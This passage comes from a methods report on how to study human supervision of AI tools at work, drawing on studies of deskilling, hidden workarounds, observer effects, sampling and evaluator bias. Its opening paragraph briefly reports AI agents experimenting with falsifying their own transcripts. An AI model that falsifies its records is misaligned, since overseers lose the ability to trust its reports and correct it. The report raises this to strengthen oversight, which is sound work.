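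These cases are few, but they are valuable because the agents were doing real tasks. They don't establish how common the behaviour is or that the agents meant to avoid being watched, but they do show why it is risky to rely on an agent's own summary, one of the shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. A researcher should take the action history from a system that the agent can't change. METR's investigators could not fully do this in August, when they had to allow for agents that had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts.

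### Beyond programming

Nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its business and developer customers were in software engineering. No other field it names, such as finance or customer service, accounted for more than a few percent. It therefore makes sense to study programmers first, but their work is unusually easy to check. They can run the code, compare it with the previous version and often undo a change. Anthropic warns that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

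Suppose the council uses an agent to rearrange home-care visits when a carer is ill. The agent moves appointments and texts the carers, and nobody can unsend those texts. The coordinator has no test to run to check the changes. She could compare the old and new schedules, but might not notice that a client who needs two carers to lift her now has one.

Some findings about programmers probably carry over to other jobs. People also pay less attention to repeated warnings in web browsers and on phones, so there is little reason to expect a care coordinator to read the fiftieth prompt more carefully than a programmer would. People may be even more likely to check an agent's result but not its actions in offices that have never kept an action history. But findings about tests, diffs and interruption rates depend heavily on the tools and tasks of programming.

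Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other workers to have more trouble than developers, because developers understand the technology best. That is plausible, but some professions have safeguards that many programmers lack, such as requiring a second nurse to check certain drugs. People could also be more cautious with technology they don't know well.

The analysts in the university security centre supervised an agent outside programming, but it could only search and draft reports. To learn how people supervise an agent that can make changes, a researcher would have to watch a care coordinator work with one that can change the schedule, then follow those changes through to the clients' homes to find out which were mistakes.

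## How can gradual harms and hidden repair work be detected?

Suppose the council has used its summary tool for a year, and the figures on the managers' dashboard have looked good throughout. Social workers save twenty minutes a visit, and the signed records contain few errors. Two problems could still be growing. The social workers may be losing the ability to write or judge summaries themselves, which researchers call *deskilling*. They may also be doing unrecorded work to make up for the tool's faults, making it seem to work better than it does.

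The dashboard misses deskilling because it measures the person and the tool together. Suppose a social worker's unaided summaries included 90% of the important facts before the tool arrived and would include only 75% now. If her summaries with the tool have included 95% all along, the dashboard's figures stay flat until the tool stops working. A six-week study would probably miss the decline too, because a skill may take months to fade. Researchers who arrive after the launch also have no earlier performance to compare with. The dashboard also leaves out the extra work, because the software records only what people do inside it.

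### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows the first year of routine use of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment at a five-site North American hospital system. The treatment has to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Specialists called dosimetrists plan the doses with physicists and with radiation oncologists, the doctors in charge. The tool, called RadPlan in the paper, generates a first plan for them to review and adjust.

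The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers logged how staff used RadPlan, ran 52 think-aloud sessions, and held 24 interviews in three rounds, near the beginning, middle and end of the year. They also ran five workshops, in which participants drew comic strips about their changing relationship with the tool.

By the hospital's own measures, RadPlan made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But within a few months, some staff became uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," said a senior oncologist, who used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan and now did so less often. A specialist said, "I approve too quickly." The researchers watched a dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. Plan quality stayed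 within acceptable limits, so the change did not show up in the hospital's figures.

Staff came to rely on RadPlan more in some cases than in others. One senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, while less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted it even on complex cases. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

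Those are reports of lost skill, which the study barely measured. The closest it came to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. Ehsan and colleagues write that the dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but give no times and describe no comparable exercise from before RadPlan arrived. To measure the loss, the researchers would have needed to time the same people on similar cases before the launch and have someone else judge the plans.

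People can misjudge their own skills in either direction. The software developers in METR's experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A dosimetrist could miss a real decline in skill, or mistake a dislike of manual planning for a decline. The interviewers also asked how "sharp" people's intuition felt and probed for signs such as quicker approvals, which may have encouraged people to report a decline. It is hard to tell how many shared the concern, because the paper quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14 but lists only 12. The drop in candidate plans is firmer evidence because the researchers saw it happen, but it shows that one person made less effort, not that she had become less able.

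A few staff tried to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. If staff had recorded the results of the weekly manual plan, it would have been an easy way to track unaided skill. The bet would have been less useful for this, because someone could win it by learning to predict RadPlan's mistakes.

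### Showing who decided what, and why

When staff asked for help deciding how far to rely on RadPlan, the researchers added a feature called Social Transparency. It showed who had done what on a case, when, and why, next to the AI's predictions. For example, a colleague's note might explain that an international patient's visa had limited the choice of treatment, a detail RadPlan's data might not include. Only clinicians could see these records, and they could hide their names. The records stayed separate from performance data.

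Participants said that seeing colleagues override RadPlan helped them judge when not to trust it, and reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a bad sign. Some said it sharpened their manual skills. One oncologist reported that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed.

The 23 violations could be checked against the plans, but the effect on skill is self-reported. The researchers helped design the feature and had no comparison group without it. The feature had been in use for months before the dosimetrists said they had become slower, so some of them evidently still felt out of practice despite it.

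One team also used the records to prevent a staff cut, by showing how often people had to correct the AI. In a later workshop, another dosimetrist described documenting rejected suggestions as building "a case file for my own necessity". This is reasonable, but it means a rise in recorded overrides could reflect worry about jobs as well as faults in RadPlan.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

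A direct test of deskilling has to measure how people perform without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients tend to prevent more cancer.

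In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because of a trial, the AI switched on and off automatically by date, so doctors still did many procedures without it. Researchers compared these procedures with those from the three months before the AI arrived.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these were so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference.

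The main objection is that much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried or tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Every centre used AI, so the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

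The procedures done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived, although the difference could be chance. If the AI helped, as many trials suggest, the rate should have gone up. The rates with and without AI could both have been lower because clinics were busier, the mix of patients had changed, or doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

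Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the abilities of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change on their own within a few months. By the same reasoning, AI would be unlikely to erode them that quickly. A change in attention seems more likely, and the researchers suggest that doctors used to AI may become less focused and motivated without it. Attention might recover within days of removing the AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

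Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for growths and more on making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that staff need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish study could not test this idea because it had no data on how doctors spent their time during examinations. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

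### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

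The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed clearly from its starting rate.

This result and the Polish one could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline might appear during regular use and disappear afterwards. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the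 final phase, and the group's two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect, because AI remained in use in half the examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half of them without AI. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI was introduced kept improving, while those who had found fewer showed no significant change. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years anyway, so the study can't rule out that AI slowed their progress.

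AI could also help people build skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore weak even in colonoscopy, where researchers can count what doctors find. It is weaker still in radiation planning, where the loss is mostly people's own impression. Neither result is much evidence about social workers, so the council would have to test its own staff.

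### Repairs that nobody records

In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them got an AI project working at a university. The project was meant to let staff without technical training ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund, but the fund's transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than Copilot could process at once. The researcher privately wrote a program that condensed the data into short reports, and Copilot answered questions from those.

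The program solved the problem, but it also created an unofficial system outside the university's normal controls. If the program left out refunds, for instance, every answer about spending could be wrong even though Copilot had read the program's reports correctly. Anyone who tested Copilot on these reports might have found that it worked well, without learning that it could not handle the original log.

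Besides writing the program, the researcher reassured colleagues who feared for their jobs and dealt with a manager who had publicly questioned the researcher's job title. This is one person's account, based on field notes and emails, and the manager might describe the dispute very differently. The account of the technical work doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and an outside observer might never have heard of the program because the researcher wrote it in private.

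A similar workaround in the council office could prevent harm and hide a defect at the same time. Suppose the tool leaves out one fall in ten. Social workers notice this and begin to end each recording by dictating a short list of risks, which the tool reliably includes. Over 400 visits in which a client mentions a fall, the results might look like this:

| | Falls missing from the draft | Extra staff time |
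|---|---|---|
| The tool without the dictated list | 40 | None |
| The tool with the dictated list | 4 | About 13 hours, at two minutes a visit |

The workaround protects 36 clients from a draft that leaves out their fall, but it also makes a tool with a 10% omission rate appear to have a 1% rate. Comparing drafts with signed summaries would not reveal the problem, because the social workers correct for it before the tool writes anything. Even comparing the drafts with the recordings would show only four omissions. The vendor has no reason to fix the fault, and a temporary worker who doesn't know about the dictated list will miss one fall in ten.

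Researchers could find the tool's own error rate by cutting the dictated lists from copies of the recordings and running the edited copies through the tool again. But they would first have to learn that the lists exist, which would probably take a day with the social workers.

Deskilling makes hidden repairs more dangerous, because people can only correct faults they notice. If the social workers gradually stop noticing what the drafts leave out, more errors will reach the records even though the software hasn't changed.

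### Staff who cannot refuse the tool

Workers are more likely to repair a tool quietly if they can't refuse to use it. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI in US social work, home care and school teaching. Women do most of this work, and people with more power often underestimate the skill it takes. The paper argues that developers who underestimate that skill build tools that fit the work badly. Workers then compensate for the poor fit, often unnoticed, or take the blame when the tool fails. Either way, nobody learns how much skill the job needs, and the next tool has the same problem.

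One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child maltreatment. It estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, but the staff who screened the reports had to assess immediate danger. When they sent in feedback about scores, they got explanations of why the scores were right. Managers also expected them not to disagree with the tool too often, so they limited their objections to the cases that mattered most.

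Override records are misleading when workers limit how often they overrule a tool to protect themselves. Suppose a screener thinks 30 of 100 scores are wrong but believes she can safely overrule only 10. The log would show 90% agreement, which a manager might take as evidence that the tool works. Researchers could check for this by asking her to judge copies of old cases before seeing their scores, in a setting where disagreeing carries no risk for her.

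Evaluations can leave out workers' labour in other ways. Kawakami and colleagues cite a review of 27 papers on care robots, which found that the robots seldom saved time because staff had to operate and maintain them. In schools, evaluators usually measure what pupils learn from an AI tutor rather than what teachers do to fit it into a lesson. One AI tutor let pupils work at their own pace, although teachers had to keep the class roughly together.

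By contrast, many doctors ignored early decision-support software, and Kawakami and colleagues argue that this pushed developers to consult them. The comparison is plausible, but it can't establish that low status causes AI projects to fail, because the researchers chose occupations they had already worked with and the doctors' early software failed too. The cases are more useful as a warning that regular use of a tool doesn't show that it works, especially when staff have to use it.

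### A year-long study of two offices

The council could look for both problems in a single study if the study started before the launch. Suppose 24 social workers in two offices take part, and the second office gets the tool a year after the first. If unaided performance falls in both offices over that year, the tool probably isn't the cause.

Before the launch, and again after three, six and twelve months, each social worker watches two recorded visits with actors and writes a summary without AI. A marker who doesn't know when the summary was written checks it against a list of important facts. Different people get the recordings in different orders, so one difficult recording doesn't look like a loss of skill. Each round also includes an AI draft with planted errors, because catching errors is the skill the job will still require. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals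 track performance with and without AI separately. Weekly tests would be a mistake, since the extra practice might prevent the decline the researchers are looking for.

The tool logs how long each draft stays open before the social worker signs it. Most people take about a minute to read a 200-word summary, so anyone who signs after ten seconds has not read it properly. Participants in the radiation study proposed an alert for instant approvals. A fall in review time from four minutes to two is harder to interpret, because social workers may be skipping checks or getting better at them. Screen recordings from a few shifts would show whether they still open their notes.

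For one week every three months, staff also keep a workaround log. They write down anything they did to make the tool work that isn't in the manual, how long it took, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The entries go to the researchers rather than managers. An observer also spends a day with each team that week, because people stop noticing workarounds they use every day. New staff are especially useful to ask because the workarounds still seem strange to them.

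Finally, the researchers interview people two, six and eleven months after the launch. They ask about the last summary each person signed and mention skills only at the end, to avoid suggesting the answer. They also interview anyone who leaves, because those people may speak more freely.

The results mean more in combination than separately:

| Result after a year | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
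|---|---|---|
| Unaided summaries get worse, but staff catch as many planted errors | Staff write less but still judge drafts well | Practise for days when the tool is down |
| Staff catch fewer planted errors | Their judgement or attention has slipped | Add regular work without AI and retest |
| Checking time falls, but staff catch as many planted errors | They have become quicker at checking | Keep measuring |
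| Staff say their skills are fading, but the tests show no change | They have lost confidence, or the tests miss the skill they mean | Ask for examples and build a test from them |
| Signed records are accurate, but the workaround log is long | Staff are repairing a faulty tool | Test the tool without the workarounds and have the vendor fix it |

The most urgent case would be a long workaround log combined with staff catching fewer planted errors. The records might still look accurate, but they would depend on people who were getting worse at noticing the tool's mistakes. The council should then have a second person check the drafts until the vendor fixes the faults.

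## How far can the findings of a field study be trusted?

Suppose observers in the council office see social workers compare 90% of the AI's drafts with their notes before signing. The social workers may have taken more care because someone was watching. Those who volunteered may have been more careful than their colleagues, or a manager may have sent the observers to the best team. Even if the figure is right for that team this month, it may not hold in another office or after the vendor's next update.

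### When people know someone is watching

*Reactivity*, also called the Hawthorne effect, is a change in people's behaviour caused by being observed. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from hand hygiene in hospitals, because sensors or disguised observers can record the same behaviour when staff don't know anyone is counting.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a hospital in Taiwan. The open observers were mostly nurses. The secret observers were students on placement, who memorised what they saw and wrote it down soon afterwards. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. Under open observation, staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that called for it, compared with 55% under secret observation.

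Nurses reacted to being observed much more than physicians did. Their rate rose from 54% to 84% when they knew about the observer, while the physicians' rate rose from 57% to 68%. A manager who relied on open observation would have thought nurses far more careful than physicians, although the secret observers found physicians slightly ahead. Reactivity can therefore reverse a comparison between two groups as well as inflate an overall figure.

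*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) used dispensers that logged every use in a German intensive care unit. Staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the required occasions while a trained student openly watched. The dispensers recorded an average of 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 on mornings without. The researchers estimate from the dispenser records that the true rate was 53%, but their published averages imply about 47%. The extra cleaning stopped as soon as the student left. A well-known hygiene specialist had previously recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit, so staff who mistake a researcher for an inspector will probably work unusually carefully.

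Researchers can try to limit reactivity by keeping visits short. In the trial *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers with a cover story stayed for only 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that hand cleaning increased once an observer had been present for about that long. That is enough time to watch hand cleaning from a corridor, but not to follow a benefits claim. Field researchers more often stay for weeks and hope that staff get used to them, although Wu and colleagues note that there is no standard way to achieve this.

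A better remedy is to compare observed and unobserved periods using records that exist for both. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) did this in a Brazilian intensive care unit. When a human observer was present, sensors recorded hand cleaning on 70.6% of occasions, compared with 40.3% when none was. The observers were off-duty doctors in uniform who believed staff never learned what they were counting. Some of the gap may reflect the time of day, since the observers came for up to 15 minutes while the sensors ran day and night.

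The council could similarly use logs to compare how long drafts stay open on days with and without an observer, though logs can't show how carefully someone reads. If the typical time falls from four minutes to one when no observer is present, the 90% figure doesn't describe ordinary work.

The 2024 review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three factors that influence how much observation changes behavior: many opportunities for observation, low usual compliance and ease of compliance. Social workers sign many drafts, and opening the notes beside a draft is easy, so observers should expect a large effect if staff usually skip this step. Noticing that a draft has dropped the words "most days" is harder to do on demand, so observation may make people check more often without making them much better at it.

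People change their behavior when they are observed, and this reactivity usually makes work look safer than it is. Errors that people miss while being observed are therefore more convincing evidence than a week without errors, unless the observer made those people nervous.

### Who takes part, and who chooses them

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at a software company that commissioned the research. One staff member interviewed colleagues who were available and willing. Of the 65 people who answered a question about the company's AI policy, 59 knew of no policy or were unclear about its details. Verì could not establish a response rate and says the counts describe only the people interviewed.

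Researchers who record refusals can at least work out how misleading their sample could be. Suppose they invite 20 social workers at random and 12 agree, of whom nine (75%) routinely open their notes. The share among all 20 could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the eight who refused routinely open their notes, to 85%, if all eight do. The council's logs could narrow this range if they cover all 20, although people who refuse because they use a private chatbot would leave little trace in them.

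Refusals to take part can also increase as a tool improves. In METR's second productivity experiment, for example, developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Managers can introduce a similar bias. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied a large software firm that gave human customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. Managers chose who got access and when. Before they had the assistant, the chosen agents already resolved 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. A simple comparison of the two groups after the launch would have counted this existing difference as an effect of the AI.

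A manager who hopes for a favourable report may send researchers to a well-staffed office. Researchers can avoid this by choosing from a full list of offices, either at random or by picking those with the most complaints. They can't do much about employers who refuse to take part, and those employers may run worse workplaces.

### Evaluators who built the tool

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes as they write them and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

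The researchers included staff from Penda and from OpenAI, which made the underlying model. People who work on a product know where it is likely to fail. In early testing, for instance, Penda found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. But these researchers also have reasons to want a good result, and they choose what to measure. Ratings of the visits by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a larger benefit than physicians' ratings did, with 22% fewer treatment errors.

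One remedy is to give outsiders control of the evaluation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Research assistants telephoned patients without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and an expert panel decided whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The evaluation was only partly independent, because two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

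The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Clinicians with the tool also wrote better notes in the trial, and Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how many patients felt better. The choice of outcome may matter more than who did the research. Not telling the reviewers which clinicians had AI doesn't solve this problem, because the tool changes the notes they review.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 21 health workers at two Nigerian clinics. Each worker wrote a care plan for a patient, then revised it after AI feedback. A physician examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

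The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This is direct evidence of weak oversight, although the workers may have taken less care than usual because the physician would treat the patient anyway. A comparable check of the council's tool would be to listen to the recording or speak to the client, rather than ask an expert whether the summary reads well.

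### A tool that changes during the study

Penda kept revising AI Consult during the first part of Korom and colleagues' study. The tool's effect grew afterwards, when Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Either the better software or the encouragement, or both, could explain the increase.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by keeping the model version fixed, as Agweyu and colleagues did. Their trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, but the journal did not accept the paper until June 2026. By then the model, GPT-4o, was well out of date. Keeping the version fixed may also delay a safety improvement. Jabbour and colleagues instead recommend repeated evaluations that focus on outcomes for people rather than on a particular model.

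If an update can't wait, researchers can record the version used for each case and analyse the versions separately, but a small sample may leave too few cases for each version. Split evenly among three versions, the 84 claims observed in the benefits office would provide only 28 for each.

### No harm in 108 cases

Suppose researchers follow 108 cases and nobody comes to harm. By the same rule of thumb as for repeat tests, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 108, or 2.8%. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases when the true rate is *p*:

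*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

At any higher rate, a harmless run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. This limit is called the 95% upper bound.

The cases are rarely independent, because one worker handles many of them. If six workers handle 18 cases each and one of them never checks drafts, all 18 of that worker's cases carry the same risk. Statisticians describe this similarity with a within-worker correlation. It is 0 if two cases from the same worker are no more alike than cases from different workers, and 1 if a worker's cases all turn out the same. The *design effect* shows how much the similarity reduces the value of the sample:

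*design effect = 1 + (cases per worker − 1) × correlation*

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.1, or 2.7. The 108 cases are then equivalent to 108 ÷ 2.7, or 40, independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. The bound would be even higher if a few workers handled most of the cases, as in the security operations centre.

More cases from the same workers help surprisingly little:

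| Harmless cases, with a correlation of 0.1 | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 workers, 18 cases each | 2.7 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 6 workers, 180 cases each | 18.9 | 57 | 5.3% |
| 60 workers, 18 cases each | 2.7 | 400 | 0.75% |

The bound stays at or above 5% however long researchers watch the same six people. They would learn much more by observing many people for less time each.

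The correlation is usually a guess, because it can't be estimated from a study with no harmful events. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. At that value, the bound for six workers with 18 cases each would be about 3%. But a patient's recovery depends heavily on the illness, whereas how carefully a draft is checked probably depends more on the worker's habits, so 0.1 is a reasonably cautious value for failures of oversight.

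The calculation also assumes that researchers would notice every harm. If they would notice only half, the bounds double.

To show that harm occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 independent cases with no harm. At the benefits office's pace of 84 observed claims in three weeks, observing that many would take about two years. With a design effect of 2.7, they would need 8,100 cases, or 18 from each of 450 workers.

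Comparing harm with and without AI takes even more data. Of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan trial, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

Researchers can instead count the errors that might lead to harm, which are much more common than harm itself. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from the same Kenyan clinics, made with an earlier version of the tool. The physicians found harmful AI advice in 115 records, and in 67 of those the advice reached the final notes. In another 118 records, a risk in the clinician's original notes had disappeared after the AI's feedback. The reviews give developers many problems to fix, but the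 counts don't measure how many patients the advice would have hurt or protected.

### What carries over to another workplace

In the benefits office, officers missed five of 11 important omissions. Another office could have a very different rate because it has more experienced officers, fewer late letters or a shorter queue. Watching more claims in the first office would give a more precise estimate of its rate, but it wouldn't show how much offices differ. All the claims from one office share managers, training and software settings, so they count as a single cluster when estimating variation between offices.

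A finding about how a mistake happens is more likely to apply elsewhere than a finding about how often it happens. One carefully traced case, such as the late letter that Officer B missed after misreading the green tick, is enough to show that a mistake can happen. Another office can then check whether its letters arrive late, whether its tool writes a new summary and what its officers think the tick means. It doesn't need to know how often the first office made the mistake.

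Mechanisms may be as specific to one site as rates are. Perhaps officers misread the tick because of a training slide that only their office used. A mechanism found at one site is therefore a hypothesis about other offices, rather than a general law, until someone studies those offices too.

Comparing sites can test whether a finding holds elsewhere. In Taiwan, Germany and Brazil, people cleaned their hands more often when they were being observed, even though the researchers recorded this in different ways. But the size of the effect varied widely, and in Taiwan there was no clear effect among caregivers, for whom there were only 106 matched pairs.

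In *Generative AI in Action (2026)*, researchers randomly gave human customer support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba access to an AI assistant. The agents with access finished chats faster, as the agents at the software firm had. But customer ratings rose at Alibaba and hardly changed at the software firm, so faster chats don't reliably make customers happier.

The most useful second site to study is one that differs from the first in the suspected cause. For the benefits tool, that would be an office where the software writes a new summary whenever a letter arrives. If officers there miss just as many late letters, the outdated summary is probably not the main problem.

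### Adding an experiment to the fieldwork

Observers who find 12 errors after a workplace introduces an AI tool can't tell how many there would have been without it. To find out, they need to compare the tool's users with similar workers who don't have it. An employer can randomly choose who gets the tool, or introduce it in stages so that those still waiting serve as the comparison.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a firm that introduced an AI assistant to its support agents in stages, on a schedule the researchers didn't set. Their data covered 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom worked with the assistant during the study. Agents on the same team started at different times because the firm had a limited budget and only two trainers to run the required sessions. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output after getting access with the change over the same months among agents without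 access. This removed the effects of lasting differences between agents, such as the higher initial output of those chosen for access, and of changes that affected everyone, such as the tax season. The estimated productivity gain fell from 23.9% to 15.2% as the researchers added controls for individual agents and their experience.

The method works only if agents with and without access would otherwise have changed at the same pace. They would not have done so if managers had given access to people who were about to improve. In interviews, employees of the AI's developer offered some reassurance, explaining that managers put teammates in different training sessions to avoid disrupting customer service. A researcher with only the productivity data would not have known this. The study measured speed, resolved problems and customer satisfaction, but not whether bad advice later harmed a customer.

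The Kenyan research comes closer to combining an experiment with fieldwork on safety. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the AI's advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. The trial data don't show why clinicians responded as they did. They may have been too busy, known something that wasn't in the notes, or already told the patient the plan, which Penda had found made clinicians reluctant to change it.

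Fieldwork could help explain those decisions, but the available fieldwork predates the version of the tool used in the trial. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* combined usage logs with interviews and focus groups involving 42 Penda staff. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of consultations between February and October 2024, and whether clinicians used it depended partly on how complex a case seemed. At that time, they had to ask the tool for advice. By the trial, it checked their notes automatically, so the interviews can't show why clinicians rejected its alerts.

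The council could compare teams and observe them at the same time. Suppose it has 12 teams and draws lots to decide when each one gets the summary tool. Observers would visit both the teams using the tool and those still waiting for it, because otherwise the council might mistake the effect of being observed for the effect of the tool. The comparison would show whether important facts go missing more or less often with AI, and the observers could find out how.

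Randomly assigning individual social workers would provide more independent comparisons, but colleagues might share the tool or copy one another's habits. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the AI. Assigning whole teams would prevent most of this, but 12 teams of ten would provide weaker evidence than 120 social workers assigned separately, for the same reason that 18 cases from one worker provide weaker evidence than 18 cases from different workers.

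## Who gets access to the workplace, and what protects the people observed?

Researchers need someone to give them access to the council's 12 teams, and whoever gives it can usually influence what the researchers see or publish. Researchers can also reach staff without the employer's help, but then they rarely see the work itself.

| Route | What researchers can learn | What it costs in independence |
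|---|---|---|
| Employment at the site | Daily habits, informal advice, problems nobody thinks to mention | The employer can dismiss the researcher, who may also grow loyal to colleagues |
| Partnership with the employer | Real tasks, logs and finished work | The employer can choose the site and may want to approve the report |
| Commissioned audit | Internal documents and managers' explanations | The client pays, and helps decide what the auditors examine |
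| Recruitment through unions or online communities | What workers hide from managers | The employer has little influence, but union officials or moderators may affect who takes part |
| Formal evaluator agreement | Unreleased models, internal data and the company's own staff | The company negotiates the scope and can remove information from the report |

Researchers can combine these routes. They might watch the benefits office with the manager's permission, for instance, and interview former officers through a union.

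### Around the employer, or through it

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied how Amazon warehouse workers respond to the systems that track their speed. The researchers had little direct access to the warehouses and believed partnering with Amazon would have constrained their results. Instead, Cheon spent two years following two Reddit forums and a Discord channel run by workers, and interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 US states.

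The workers described things that an official visit might well have missed. At first, some did not know how Amazon measured their speed. The scanners recorded picking and packing but not jobs such as training, so a worker who taught new staff had to enter a code to avoid appearing idle. They also described "tricks" for coping with the tracking, which they had good reason to hide from anyone Amazon had brought in.

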